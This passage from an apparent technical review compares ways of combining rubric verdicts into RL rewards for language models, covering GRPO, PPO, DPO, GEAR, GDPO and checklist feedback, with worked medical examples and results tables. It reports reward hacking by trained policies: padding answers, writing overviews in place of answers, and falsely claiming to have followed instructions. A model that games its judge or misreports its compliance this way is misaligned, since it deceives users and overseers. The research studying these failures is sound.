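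One possible grouping of the bicarbonate rubric puts the dose formula, the 150 mEq recommendation and the overcorrection warning together (2.9 points), the explanation and the calculation steps together (1.4), and the two criteria about the patient's values together (1.0). B loses all 2.9 points for treatment because it omits the dose. The rewards become 1.00 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.19 for D. C now scores above B, and B still scores above D, so this grouping keeps some of the partial credit that the gate discarded. C's reward equals the mean of the four rewards, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage it.

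Grouping can also shift the incentive towards the criterion the policy most often misses. Suppose the policy applies the formula in 90% of rollouts, gives the warning in 80% and recommends the right dose in only 20%, all independently. Recommending the right dose ten percentage points more often would add 0.019 to the average reward under the weighted sum, but 0.039 under this grouping. The same improvement in the warning would add 0.017 under the sum, but only 0.010 under the grouping. If the policy met each of the three criteria only 20% of the time, however, improving any one of them by ten points would add just 0.002 under the grouping.

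To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub. In the table, coverage is the HealthBench score on each prompt's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and each result for a trained model is the average of three runs.

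| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
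| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When told only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, and neither did shorter answers.

In medicine, grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the original checklist and gives one overall rating, did as well as ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria. Since implicit aggregation is simpler, the experiment gives little reason to prefer ProRubric in medicine. ProRubric did clearly better in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and none of the simpler changes recovered more than 3.2.

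The version with all criteria in one group is close to a gate on the whole rubric. As expected, many of its groups of rollouts (about two-thirds) received identical rewards, and coverage was lower. Giving partial credit for each group of criteria made almost no difference, so the paper doesn't claim that all-or-nothing verdicts are better.

Every trained policy in the table is still less appropriate than the untrained model. ProRubric adds the groups' points together, so a response can still make up for failing one group by doing well on others. In the editing test, naming an extra item raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points and dropping the key advice lowered it by the same amount, so a response with both edits would get the same reward as the original.

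These results cast some doubt on PRBench's rule that each criterion should test only one thing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* argues that a literal reading of such a rule weakens the reward, and that a criterion should cover the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For the bicarbonate question, that unit might be a safe first dose together with its warning. However, a judge can make mistakes about partial credit on such a criterion, which was the original reason for splitting criteria.

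### Credit that depends on another criterion

Sometimes one criterion only makes sense if the response meets another. For example, a response shouldn't earn points for using evidence well if the evidence is false, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these relations as a graph for each prompt, with arrows from each criterion to those that depend on it.

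Their method, GEAR, reduces the score of a dependent criterion when its premise probably fails:

adjusted score = judge's score × (p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the premise's adjusted score, used as an estimate of the probability that the premise holds, and r is the share of credit kept if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set r to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. When a criterion has several premises, the reductions multiply. The adjusted scores then go into the usual signed sum.

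In the bicarbonate example, the explanation of why only a partial correction comes first could depend strongly on recommending the 150 mEq dose. B explains the partial correction but omits the dose, so it keeps 0.14 of the 0.7 points and its reward falls from 0.81 to 0.71, still above C's 0.55. GEAR removes credit for a criterion when the one it depends on isn't met, but it doesn't give the dose more weight. If the judge were only 50% sure that B gave the dose, the explanation would keep 60% of its points, so an uncertain verdict does less damage than it would with a gate.

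Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only the reward formula. Each score below is the mean across three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, with three runs each.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating uses the same graph but removes all credit from a criterion whose premise fails. It did worse than ignoring the dependencies, which Lv and colleagues attribute to noisy verdicts. The training judge was Qwen3-8B, which had led to very poor results in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, so a hard gate might do better with a more accurate judge. This form of hard gating also zeroes only the dependent criteria, so the result isn't direct evidence against a gate on the Essentials.

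The graph has to be right, because randomly rearranging its arrows lowered the HealthBench score from 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 from the plain sum. Two annotators checked 180 of the arrows and judged 91.7% valid, but they didn't look for missing ones.

When Lv and colleagues kept the weighted sum but wrote each premise into the text of the criterion that depends on it, the average over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer could therefore get just over half the gain by stating the dependencies in the criteria, without changing the formula.

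### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

Most of the verdicts so far have been 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues cite work in which replacing rating scales with narrow yes-or-no questions made raters agree more often. A person may hesitate between 3 and 4 out of 5 when rating completeness, but can usually say whether an answer mentions a drug.

Binary verdicts lose detail. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, assumes that the judge reaches each verdict by comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5, hidden scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. All the scores could move closer to the cutoff, or further from it, without changing any verdict. Cole recommends at least three grades, such as 0 for not met, 0.5 for partly met and 1 for fully met. His statistical model fitted results from mathematics and science problems fairly well but failed on HealthBench, the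 closest of his datasets to rubric-based training.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the lost detail affects rankings. Its judges answer "Yes" or "No" for each criterion. The graded score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", so a score of 0 means the judge finds both equally likely. The binary score records only which answer is more likely. The correct order depends on how many criteria each response actually meets. The table shows how often each score put a whole group of responses in the correct order, and how often it put a best response first.

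| Judge | Dataset | Whole order, binary | Whole order, graded | Best first, binary | Best first, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 31.4% | 75.3% | 68.1% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 2.3% | 14.9% | 54.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 62.8% | 84.9% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 17.2% | 37.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

With the stronger judge, binary verdicts look much worse at ordering whole groups but only slightly worse at finding the best response, probably because the two tests score ties differently. A tie between two unequal responses counts as a failure in the ordering test, while a tie for first place earns partial credit in the best-response test. GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage, which loses information but is less harmful than ranking them in the wrong order.

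Graded scores give equally weighted criteria unequal influence when a judge is far more confident about some criteria than others. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as its average score when met minus its average score when unmet. With equal weights, meeting a criterion with a gain of 20 adds ten times as much to the reward as meeting one with a gain of 2.

Rescaling the scores so that every gain is equal made the graded rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. On RubricHub-6, the share of groups that Qwen3.6-27B put in the right order fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If both criteria in the example have random errors of about 3, dividing by the gains changes these to 0.15 and 1.5, so the criterion that the judge can barely assess adds most of the noise.

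Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. Their method, DCC, splits all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Suppose response X has scores of 6, 6 and −4 on three criteria, and Y has 25, −4 and −4. X meets two criteria and Y only one, but Y has the higher total, 17 to 8. The medians of the clusters are −4 and 6, so DCC reduces the 25 to 6. Y's total falls to −2, below X's 8.

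DCC put more groups in the correct order than the other methods in all four settings, though its lead over the next best was only 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Its WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw graded scores and to 52.2 with DCC. They didn't train a policy with binary verdicts, so it's unclear whether the large ranking losses in the table carry over to training. The closest thing to a test is the partial-credit version of ProRubric, which did no better than yes-or-no verdicts on the same groups.

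### Ranking tests and training runs

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, conclude instead that better criteria matter more than a more sophisticated formula for combining verdicts. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared how often four ways of averaging the verdicts picked the preferred response from a pair. A flat weighted average picked it 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. The other three methods averaged within branches of a tree, reweighted the criteria, or did both, and all came within 1.7 percentage points of the flat average.

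But all four formulas are weighted averages, so they will usually rank two responses the same way, because a response that meets more criteria tends to score higher under any of them. Qian and colleagues didn't test a gate or criteria that must hold together, so their result doesn't conflict with the success of grouping. It is consistent with the failure of triple weights in the ProRubric experiment.

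Grouping may also have worked partly by changing the verdicts. In the ProRubric experiments, the judge read each group and gave one verdict on it, instead of judging each criterion separately and leaving software to combine the results. Qian and colleagues found that this kind of context can matter, since a judge that was shown the broader category a criterion belonged to got better at identifying exactly which criteria a response violated. Its accuracy on single violations rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

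More generally, ranking tests and training runs can disagree because GRPO depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the middle response has an advantage of 0.59. With rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same but the middle response's advantage is −0.59. The two reward formulas would score the same on a ranking test, even though one reinforces the middle response and the other discourages it.

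Fan and colleagues found that two kinds of reward can rank pairs about equally well but produce policies that perform differently after training. They compared raw graded scores with scores converted into the judge's probability of "Yes". With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, both versions ranked 96.9% of pairs correctly on PointRubric and differed by 0.2 points on RubricHub-6. After training with the same judge, the policy that learned from probabilities scored 2.7 points higher on WritingBench.

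A ranking test also depends on what counts as the right order. Fan and colleagues rank responses by the number of criteria they meet, so their test would put B (six criteria) above C (three) and count a gate on the Essentials as an error. The test can measure whether a formula recovers that ranking from noisy scores, but it can't detect the fault that gates and groups are supposed to fix.

Finally, a weighted sum may rank the fixed responses in a ranking test well if few of them are padded with easy points. During training, however, the policy moves towards whatever the formula over-rewards. In a separate set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps, so the padding appeared quickly.

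The GEAR experiment is cleaner evidence that the formula for combining verdicts matters in training, because Lv and colleagues changed only the formula and kept the judging procedure the same. The average score rose by 6.2 points for one policy and 7.3 for the other. The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with gates, since the hard gate scored more than two points lower than the plain sum.

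## What PPO, GRPO and DPO do with the result

In the bicarbonate example, the effect of response C's reward of 0.55 on the policy depends on the algorithm. PPO compares the reward with a prediction, GRPO compares it with the rewards of other rollouts, and DPO uses it only to decide which of two responses is better. The same wrong verdict can therefore do a lot of damage under one algorithm and none under another.

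PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from responses the policy has just written. Both need a number for each response, and Rezaei and colleagues note that developers often use rubrics as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward in such algorithms. DPO is normally offline, meaning it learns from responses collected in advance.

### PPO

Bai and colleagues' Constitutional AI and Mu and colleagues' Rule Based Rewards both used reinforcement learning on a single score for each finished response. PPO turns that score into an update by maximising the following for each token (a word or part of a word):

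min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage) − β × drift

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, raising a well-rewarded token's probability by more than 20% adds nothing to the objective, which limits how much one lucky response can change the policy at once.

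Drift measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty. GRPO uses the same kind of penalty. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which drift is 0 for a token to which both models assign the same probability, 0.19 if the policy's probability is twice the starting model's, and 1.40 if it is ten times as high. The penalty slows the policy's learning of tricks that fool the judge, but it slows real improvements in the same way.

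PPO's second network, the value model, revises its prediction of the final reward as the response goes on. In the simplest version:

advantage of a token = final reward − reward predicted just before that token

Suppose the value model predicts 0.40 before C begins and 0.65 once C has recommended 150 mEq. The final reward is 0.55, so the first tokens have an advantage of +0.15 and those just after the dose have −0.10. If the value model's predictions are good, PPO can therefore reinforce one part of a response and discourage another, even though the rubric gives only one score at the end.

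If the judge wrongly credits C with explaining the partial correction, the reward rises by 0.13 and so does the advantage of every token. The tokens after the dose then have an advantage of +0.03. If the judge keeps making this mistake, the value model learns to predict the inflated reward, and the mistake no longer raises the advantage. But a response that doesn't trigger the mistake then scores below the prediction, so training makes that response less likely.

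The reward can be as coarse as two fixed values. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for multimodal generation, a judge uses a rubric to pick the better of two samples. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one, however close the choice was. Training uses PPO-style clipping and a drift penalty.

### GRPO and the criteria that cancel out

GRPO uses the same objective without a value model, which saves memory. It calculates the advantage from the group's rewards and applies it to every token in the response. If the judge gives C undeserved credit for an explanation, the update affects the dose, the warning and everything else in C by the same amount.

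Subtracting the group's mean also cancels any criterion on which all the rollouts get the same verdict. If all the rewards are equal, every rollout's advantage is zero.

Many criteria cancel out this way. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases in which a judge applied a criterion to a group of rollouts during training on medical tasks. No rollout met the criterion in 25% of cases, and every rollout met it in 36%, so about 61% had no influence on the policy. Tyagi and colleagues tested two models before training and found that about half of the criteria did not distinguish between rollouts. The weights people had given the criteria were almost unrelated to whether the criteria distinguished between rollouts, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria did not.

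An all-or-nothing reward makes ties more common. When Tyagi and colleagues rewarded only responses that met every required criterion, none of their six policies moved more than 0.2 points from its starting score. With a weighted sum, all six improved by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* keeps partial credit, adjusts the reward for the rubric's complexity, and leaves out prompts with very few criteria, which allow only a few different scores. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, close to the 50.8% of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A clinician rated 61% of the responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The baseline was the original model, before the study's supervised training stage, so the 14-point gain doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

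### Normalising each criterion separately

GRPO also loses information when the rewards differ. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives the example of two rollouts judged on two criteria worth one point each.

| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.707 and 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.414 | −0.707 and 0.707 |

In the second group, the better rollout meets both criteria instead of one. This doubles the gap between the totals and the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as in the first group.

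GDPO normalises the scores on each criterion first and then adds the results. Two rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 differ on only one criterion, so their advantages stay at ±0.707, while rollouts with totals of 0 and 2 differ on both, so their advantages become ±1.414. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that using more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO cannot learn from three rollouts that each total 1 when the first two meet one criterion and the third meets the other, although the paper says it can. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each rollout's two scores add up to zero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted yes-or-no criteria produce tied totals of 1. GDPO can break some ties when there are more criteria.

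GDPO makes almost no difference for the bicarbonate rubric. If the four responses are the whole batch, GDPO's advantages are 1.17 for A, 0.60 for B, −0.30 for C and −1.47 for D, compared with 1.19, 0.57, −0.29 and −1.47 under GRPO. B still gets a higher advantage than C, even though B doesn't give the dose, because GDPO still adds up the criteria. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, similarly criticizes GDPO because an agent that violates a safety rule can get a higher advantage than a safe one if it achieves more of its goal.

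Liu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone may not fix this, because a policy tends to optimize an easy objective even when a harder one has more weight. They recommend giving credit for the easy objective only when the response also scores well enough on the hard one, which is a form of gate.

GDPO can also magnify a judge's mistakes. If the judge decides that only one rollout in 16 meets a criterion, that rollout's normalised score is nearly four times what it would be if eight did. The larger score helps the policy learn a rare skill, but if the judge was wrong, it strongly reinforces a response that doesn't meet the criterion.

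The paper's experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, with two or three rewards each. GDPO beat GRPO in all three, with gains of up to 6.3% on one set of mathematics problems. Rubrics usually have more criteria and noisier verdicts. When Shen and colleagues compared the two methods using rubrics, with the same policy and judge, GDPO averaged 55.6 and GRPO 54.8. A variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation can also distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but it averaged 52.9.

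### Moving weight to criteria that separate the rollouts

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, starts with the human weights but gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. After each pass through the training data, it calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion and compares it with the average for that category, such as accuracy or style. It then adjusts the weights gradually, by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, and keeps each category's total weight the same.

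Suppose a category has two equally weighted criteria, one that every rollout meets and one that half of them meet. If these rates persist, the second criterion's share of the category's weight rises from 50% to about 69%.

Tyagi and colleagues say that POW3R helps by moving weight away from criteria the policy can't learn from, which widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. But GRPO divides by that spread, so rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.3 and 0.7. As *RuACT* points out, a criterion has no influence, whatever its weight, if every rollout gets the same verdict on it. POW3R can still change the relative weight of criteria that separate the rollouts, including criteria in different categories, and break ties between rollouts that meet different criteria.

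The table gives scores on difficult HealthBench prompts, averaged over three runs for each trained policy. The balanced version gives every category the same total weight but doesn't change the weights during training.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| Weighted sum | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Balanced categories | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
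| POW3R | 32.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

POW3R scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than the balanced version. Tyagi and colleagues also claim that it trains 2.5 to 4 times faster, which is harder to explain. On their image dataset, it reached a score of 46% by step 83, while the balanced version took until step 332. But POW3R's factors all start at 1 and change only after a full pass through the data, and the published settings seem to allow at most 32 prompts per step. By step 83, training would have covered at most a third of the 8,000 prompts, so the two methods would still have been using identical rewards. Unless the software worked differently from the description, the early lead must have come from chance or some other difference between the runs.

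Other researchers' results are mixed. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, POW3R averaged 53.0, below GRPO's 54.8. *RuACT* tested its own version of the idea, which beat GRPO by 0.2 points with a small policy and 0.8 with a larger one.

Shifting weight toward criteria whose verdicts differ more also assumes that those differences reflect real differences between rollouts. If every rollout meets a criterion but the judge rejects 20% of them at random, the verdicts vary almost as much as if half the rollouts had failed. POW3R would give this criterion more weight, and the policy would learn mostly from the judge's mistakes.

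*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, instead gives more weight to the criteria that rollouts miss most often. A criterion met by one rollout in 16 gets more weight than one met by eight, whereas POW3R would do the reverse. The agent scored about 0.75 near step 110, compared with 0.70 without the new weights. The method can't help when every rollout misses a criterion.

### Showing the policy what it missed

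If no rollout meets a criterion, the policy may be able to meet it but almost never does without being told. *RuACT* tested this on 100 such criteria with an untrained Qwen3-4B. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1% to 91%, while general advice raised it only to 3%. Sampling more responses helped much less than adding the criterion, since even with 64 attempts the model met only 21% of the criteria it had missed at first. Some of the 91% may have satisfied a lenient judge by echoing the criterion's wording.

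RuscaRL uses this effect by showing rubric criteria to the policy while it samples responses. More rollouts then meet the criteria, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. But users won't provide a rubric, so the policy has to learn to behave the same way without one.

RuACT shows up to three unmet criteria to a frozen copy of the policy, which then writes a response. If this response scores higher than every ordinary rollout, the policy also trains to match the copy's word-by-word predictions for the best ordinary rollout. Requiring a higher score guards against guidance that improves one part of a response at the expense of the rest.

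When every rollout meets a criterion, RuACT has a model split that criterion into narrower ones and keeps up to three that distinguish between the rollouts. Half of the original criterion's weight goes to these new criteria. With three new criteria, a rollout that meets the original and two of the new ones gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 83%, of the original weight.

The table shows average scores on two medical and two scientific benchmarks after 200 training steps.

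| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with changing weights | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| RuscaRL | 45.8 | 56.8 |
| RuACT | 47.2 | 59.1 |

RuscaRL averaged slightly higher than GRPO with both models but scored lower on HealthBench, so showing the rubric during sampling doesn't reliably help. These runs come from a paper proposing a competing method, and RuscaRL's developers might have got better results.

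Another test shows that rewards that separate more responses aren't necessarily better. With the original criteria, rewards agreed with an independent judge of quality 57.7% of the time. The narrower criteria raised this to 60.8%. Shuffling the narrower criteria lowered it to 53.6%, even though the shuffled criteria separated slightly more responses than the unshuffled ones.

### DPO and checklist feedback

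DPO needs neither a value model nor a group of rollouts. For each pair of responses, it calculates how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the starting model did:

margin = change in log-probability of preferred response − change in log-probability of rejected response

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. The parameter β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the starting model.

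In DPO, the size of the difference between two rubric scores has no effect once a developer has labelled which response is better. B has 4.3 points and C has 2.9, so the developer labels B as the preferred response. If the judge wrongly gives C another 0.7 points for its explanation, C still scores less than B and the label stays the same. Under GRPO, the same mistake changed the sign of C's advantage.

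A mistake that reverses a pair's order does more harm. With β set to 1, a pair's influence on the update is proportional to 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 if the margin is −2. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order from the label, even when the label is wrong.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses DPO with prompt-specific rubrics, a method it calls reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Four small models first answer each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat. Qwen2.5-72B then uses the instruction and answers to list the ways a response could fail, and turns these into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, each weighted from 0 to 100.

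Showing the model sample answers seems to help it write better requirements. In a manual check of 50 instructions, 90% of the requirements written this way tested only one thing, compared with 68% when the model saw only the instruction. The policy trained with them also scored higher on FollowBench, a test of following several instructions at once (75.3 compared with 72.8).

Early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the response should address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone.

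Next, the policy writes two responses to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scores each response from 0 to 100 on each requirement, 25 times, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check the requirement exactly, the model also writes that program. The program gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the method averages that score with the judge's. For example, if a response should contain the letter R three times but doesn't, and the judge gives it 80, the final score is 40.

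Each check can correct for the other's errors. One response to a prompt for a Spanish translation of a greeting was a jumble of languages. The program passed it, but the judge, using the checklist, gave it 0. Without a checklist, the judge gave it 100, the same score as a correct translation.

In each pair, the response with the higher weighted average score is labeled as preferred. The method keeps only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one requirement, so that DPO doesn't train on nearly identical responses. But this filter doesn't check that the preferred response did better on that requirement. In the bicarbonate example, the pair of B and C would probably be kept because only C gives the dose, yet B would be labeled as preferred because its weighted average is higher.

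The table compares this method with DPO on pairs chosen by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same judge without a checklist. Every method started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The FollowBench column shows how often a response satisfied every constraint, averaged over five levels of difficulty, and the IFEval column uses that test's strictest measure.

| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
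|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source that improved every score. They did best on the three tests of following instructions, although the gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points. Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, so the paper's title claims too much. Both reward models were generally better than checklists at picking the preferred response from a fixed pair, but training with them produced policies that were worse at following instructions.

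The programs and the judge each contributed to the FollowBench result. The score was 73.8 without the programs and 73.6 with the programs alone. But for a base model with no instruction training, leaving out the programs raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3. Training that model to imitate WildChat responses gave 55.8, slightly more than either, so checklist feedback seems to work better on a model that can already follow instructions reasonably well.

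### Revising the rubric while the pairs stay fixed

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a rubric to the prompt during DPO training and does not use it to grade anything. The preference pairs and their labels stay the same throughout. The rubric describes what the policy should prefer and avoid on eight aspects of quality, including reasoning, completeness and factual grounding. It accompanies every pair at first, then appears less and less often, and is absent for the last tenth of training and during testing.

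The loss uses the average log-probability per token, which keeps a response's length from inflating the margin. Adding the rubric changed the direction of the updates considerably, even though the labels were the same. The cosine similarity between updates with and without the rubric was 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction.

After a round of training, the policy reviews its own failures and can propose edits to the rubric, but only for failures the rubric doesn't already cover. A program checks that each edit is small and refers to actual evidence.

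To test whether the edits help, Chen, Wu and colleagues continued training one copy of the policy with the old rubric and another with the revised one. The results were mixed, even though the feedback used for the revision came partly from the test questions. Adding a rubric improved some scores over ordinary DPO but lowered others. Rewording the rubric also can't correct a mislabeled pair.

### On-policy and offline training compared

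Offline training usually needs fewer verdicts. The table assumes 7.5 criteria per prompt, the average for Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics.

| Training method | Judge calls per prompt |
|---|---|
| DPO, two responses | 15 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight responses | 60 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts, one pass through the data | 120 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts, three passes | 360 |
| DPO, two responses, each criterion scored 25 times | 375 |

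The last row uses RLCF's repeated scoring, which removes DPO's advantage. Grading the responses took about four days on eight GPUs, while training took about three hours. Using five scores per criterion instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. Once a developer has the labels, they can rerun DPO with different settings without more judging, whereas GRPO needs new verdicts for every run.

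The drawback is that the pairs go out of date. They contain the starting policy's responses, and after some training the policy may no longer make the mistakes in the rejected ones. It may also make new mistakes that no pair covers. A developer can sample and grade new pairs, but this gives up some of the savings.

Old pairs offer some protection against reward hacking. Under DPO, the policy can learn from those pairs only the tricks that already appear in them, whereas new tricks can emerge throughout training under PPO or GRPO. The protection is incomplete, since RLCF used DPO and still produced policies that wrote overviews instead of answers.

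Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both DPO and GRPO, using four rubric-based reward models. Two were Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, described earlier, whose judges compare pairs of responses. The other two were versions of their own system, ReVeR, which scores each response separately. ReVeR's judge can run a program to check requirements such as a word limit, and its reward puts the number of strict rules met ahead of general quality. For DPO, each reward model picked the best and worst of eight responses. The table gives the average score on tests of instruction following and conversation, on which the original model scored 53.9.

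| Reward model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Neither DPO nor GRPO was better in general, but Rubric-ARM improved the policy under DPO and made it worse under GRPO. After GRPO, the policy followed every instruction in 63.4% of IFEval prompts, down from 72.1%, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0. Most of that rise disappeared when Liu and Wang used the style-controlled version of Arena-Hard.

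The policy had learned to end some responses by explicitly claiming that it had followed the instructions. It did this in 56 of 541 IFEval responses, while the original model did it once and the policies trained with ReVeR did it at most twice. A judge that only reads the response may accept such a claim, but a program that counts words will give the same answer with or without it.

This fits the idea that on-policy training is more exposed to hacking. The original model almost never made these claims, so the DPO pairs probably contained very few of them, whereas GRPO could reinforce each one that appeared. However, Rubric-ARM's judge compares pairs of responses rather than scoring single ones, so using it with GRPO means converting its choices into rewards, which may have caused part of the problem. But Rubric-RM also compares pairs, and its policy showed no such decline.

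## Whether a higher rubric score means a better answer

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can check only what the rubric covers. Nothing else in an answer affects the reward, so training could raise the score while the answers get worse.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, claiming in their June 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that splitting a reward into separate criteria is enough to make it harder to hack. This is plausible. If a reward model gives high scores to confident summaries, a policy can raise its whole reward by adding one. Under a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, a trick that fools the judge on one criterion earns only 5% of the reward.

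But some tricks can raise the score on many criteria at once. One is to write more, because each extra sentence might match a criterion, and a sentence that matches none usually doesn't lower the score. Response A in the bicarbonate example scored 5.3 out of 5.3. It would have scored the same if it had also said that nobody needs to monitor the patient's potassium during the infusion, because none of the seven criteria covers this. That advice would be dangerous, because bicarbonate can lower potassium in the blood.

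### The same answers judged with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. For 500 prompts, they compared an answer from the end of training with one from the untrained model. The three models on their reference panel judged each pair with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

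Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 of the prompts. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answer 82% of the time when the vote with the rubric went to the trained model's answer, and 86% of the time when it went to the untrained model's. The result with the rubric therefore gave almost no information about which answer the same models would prefer without it.

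The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
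| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
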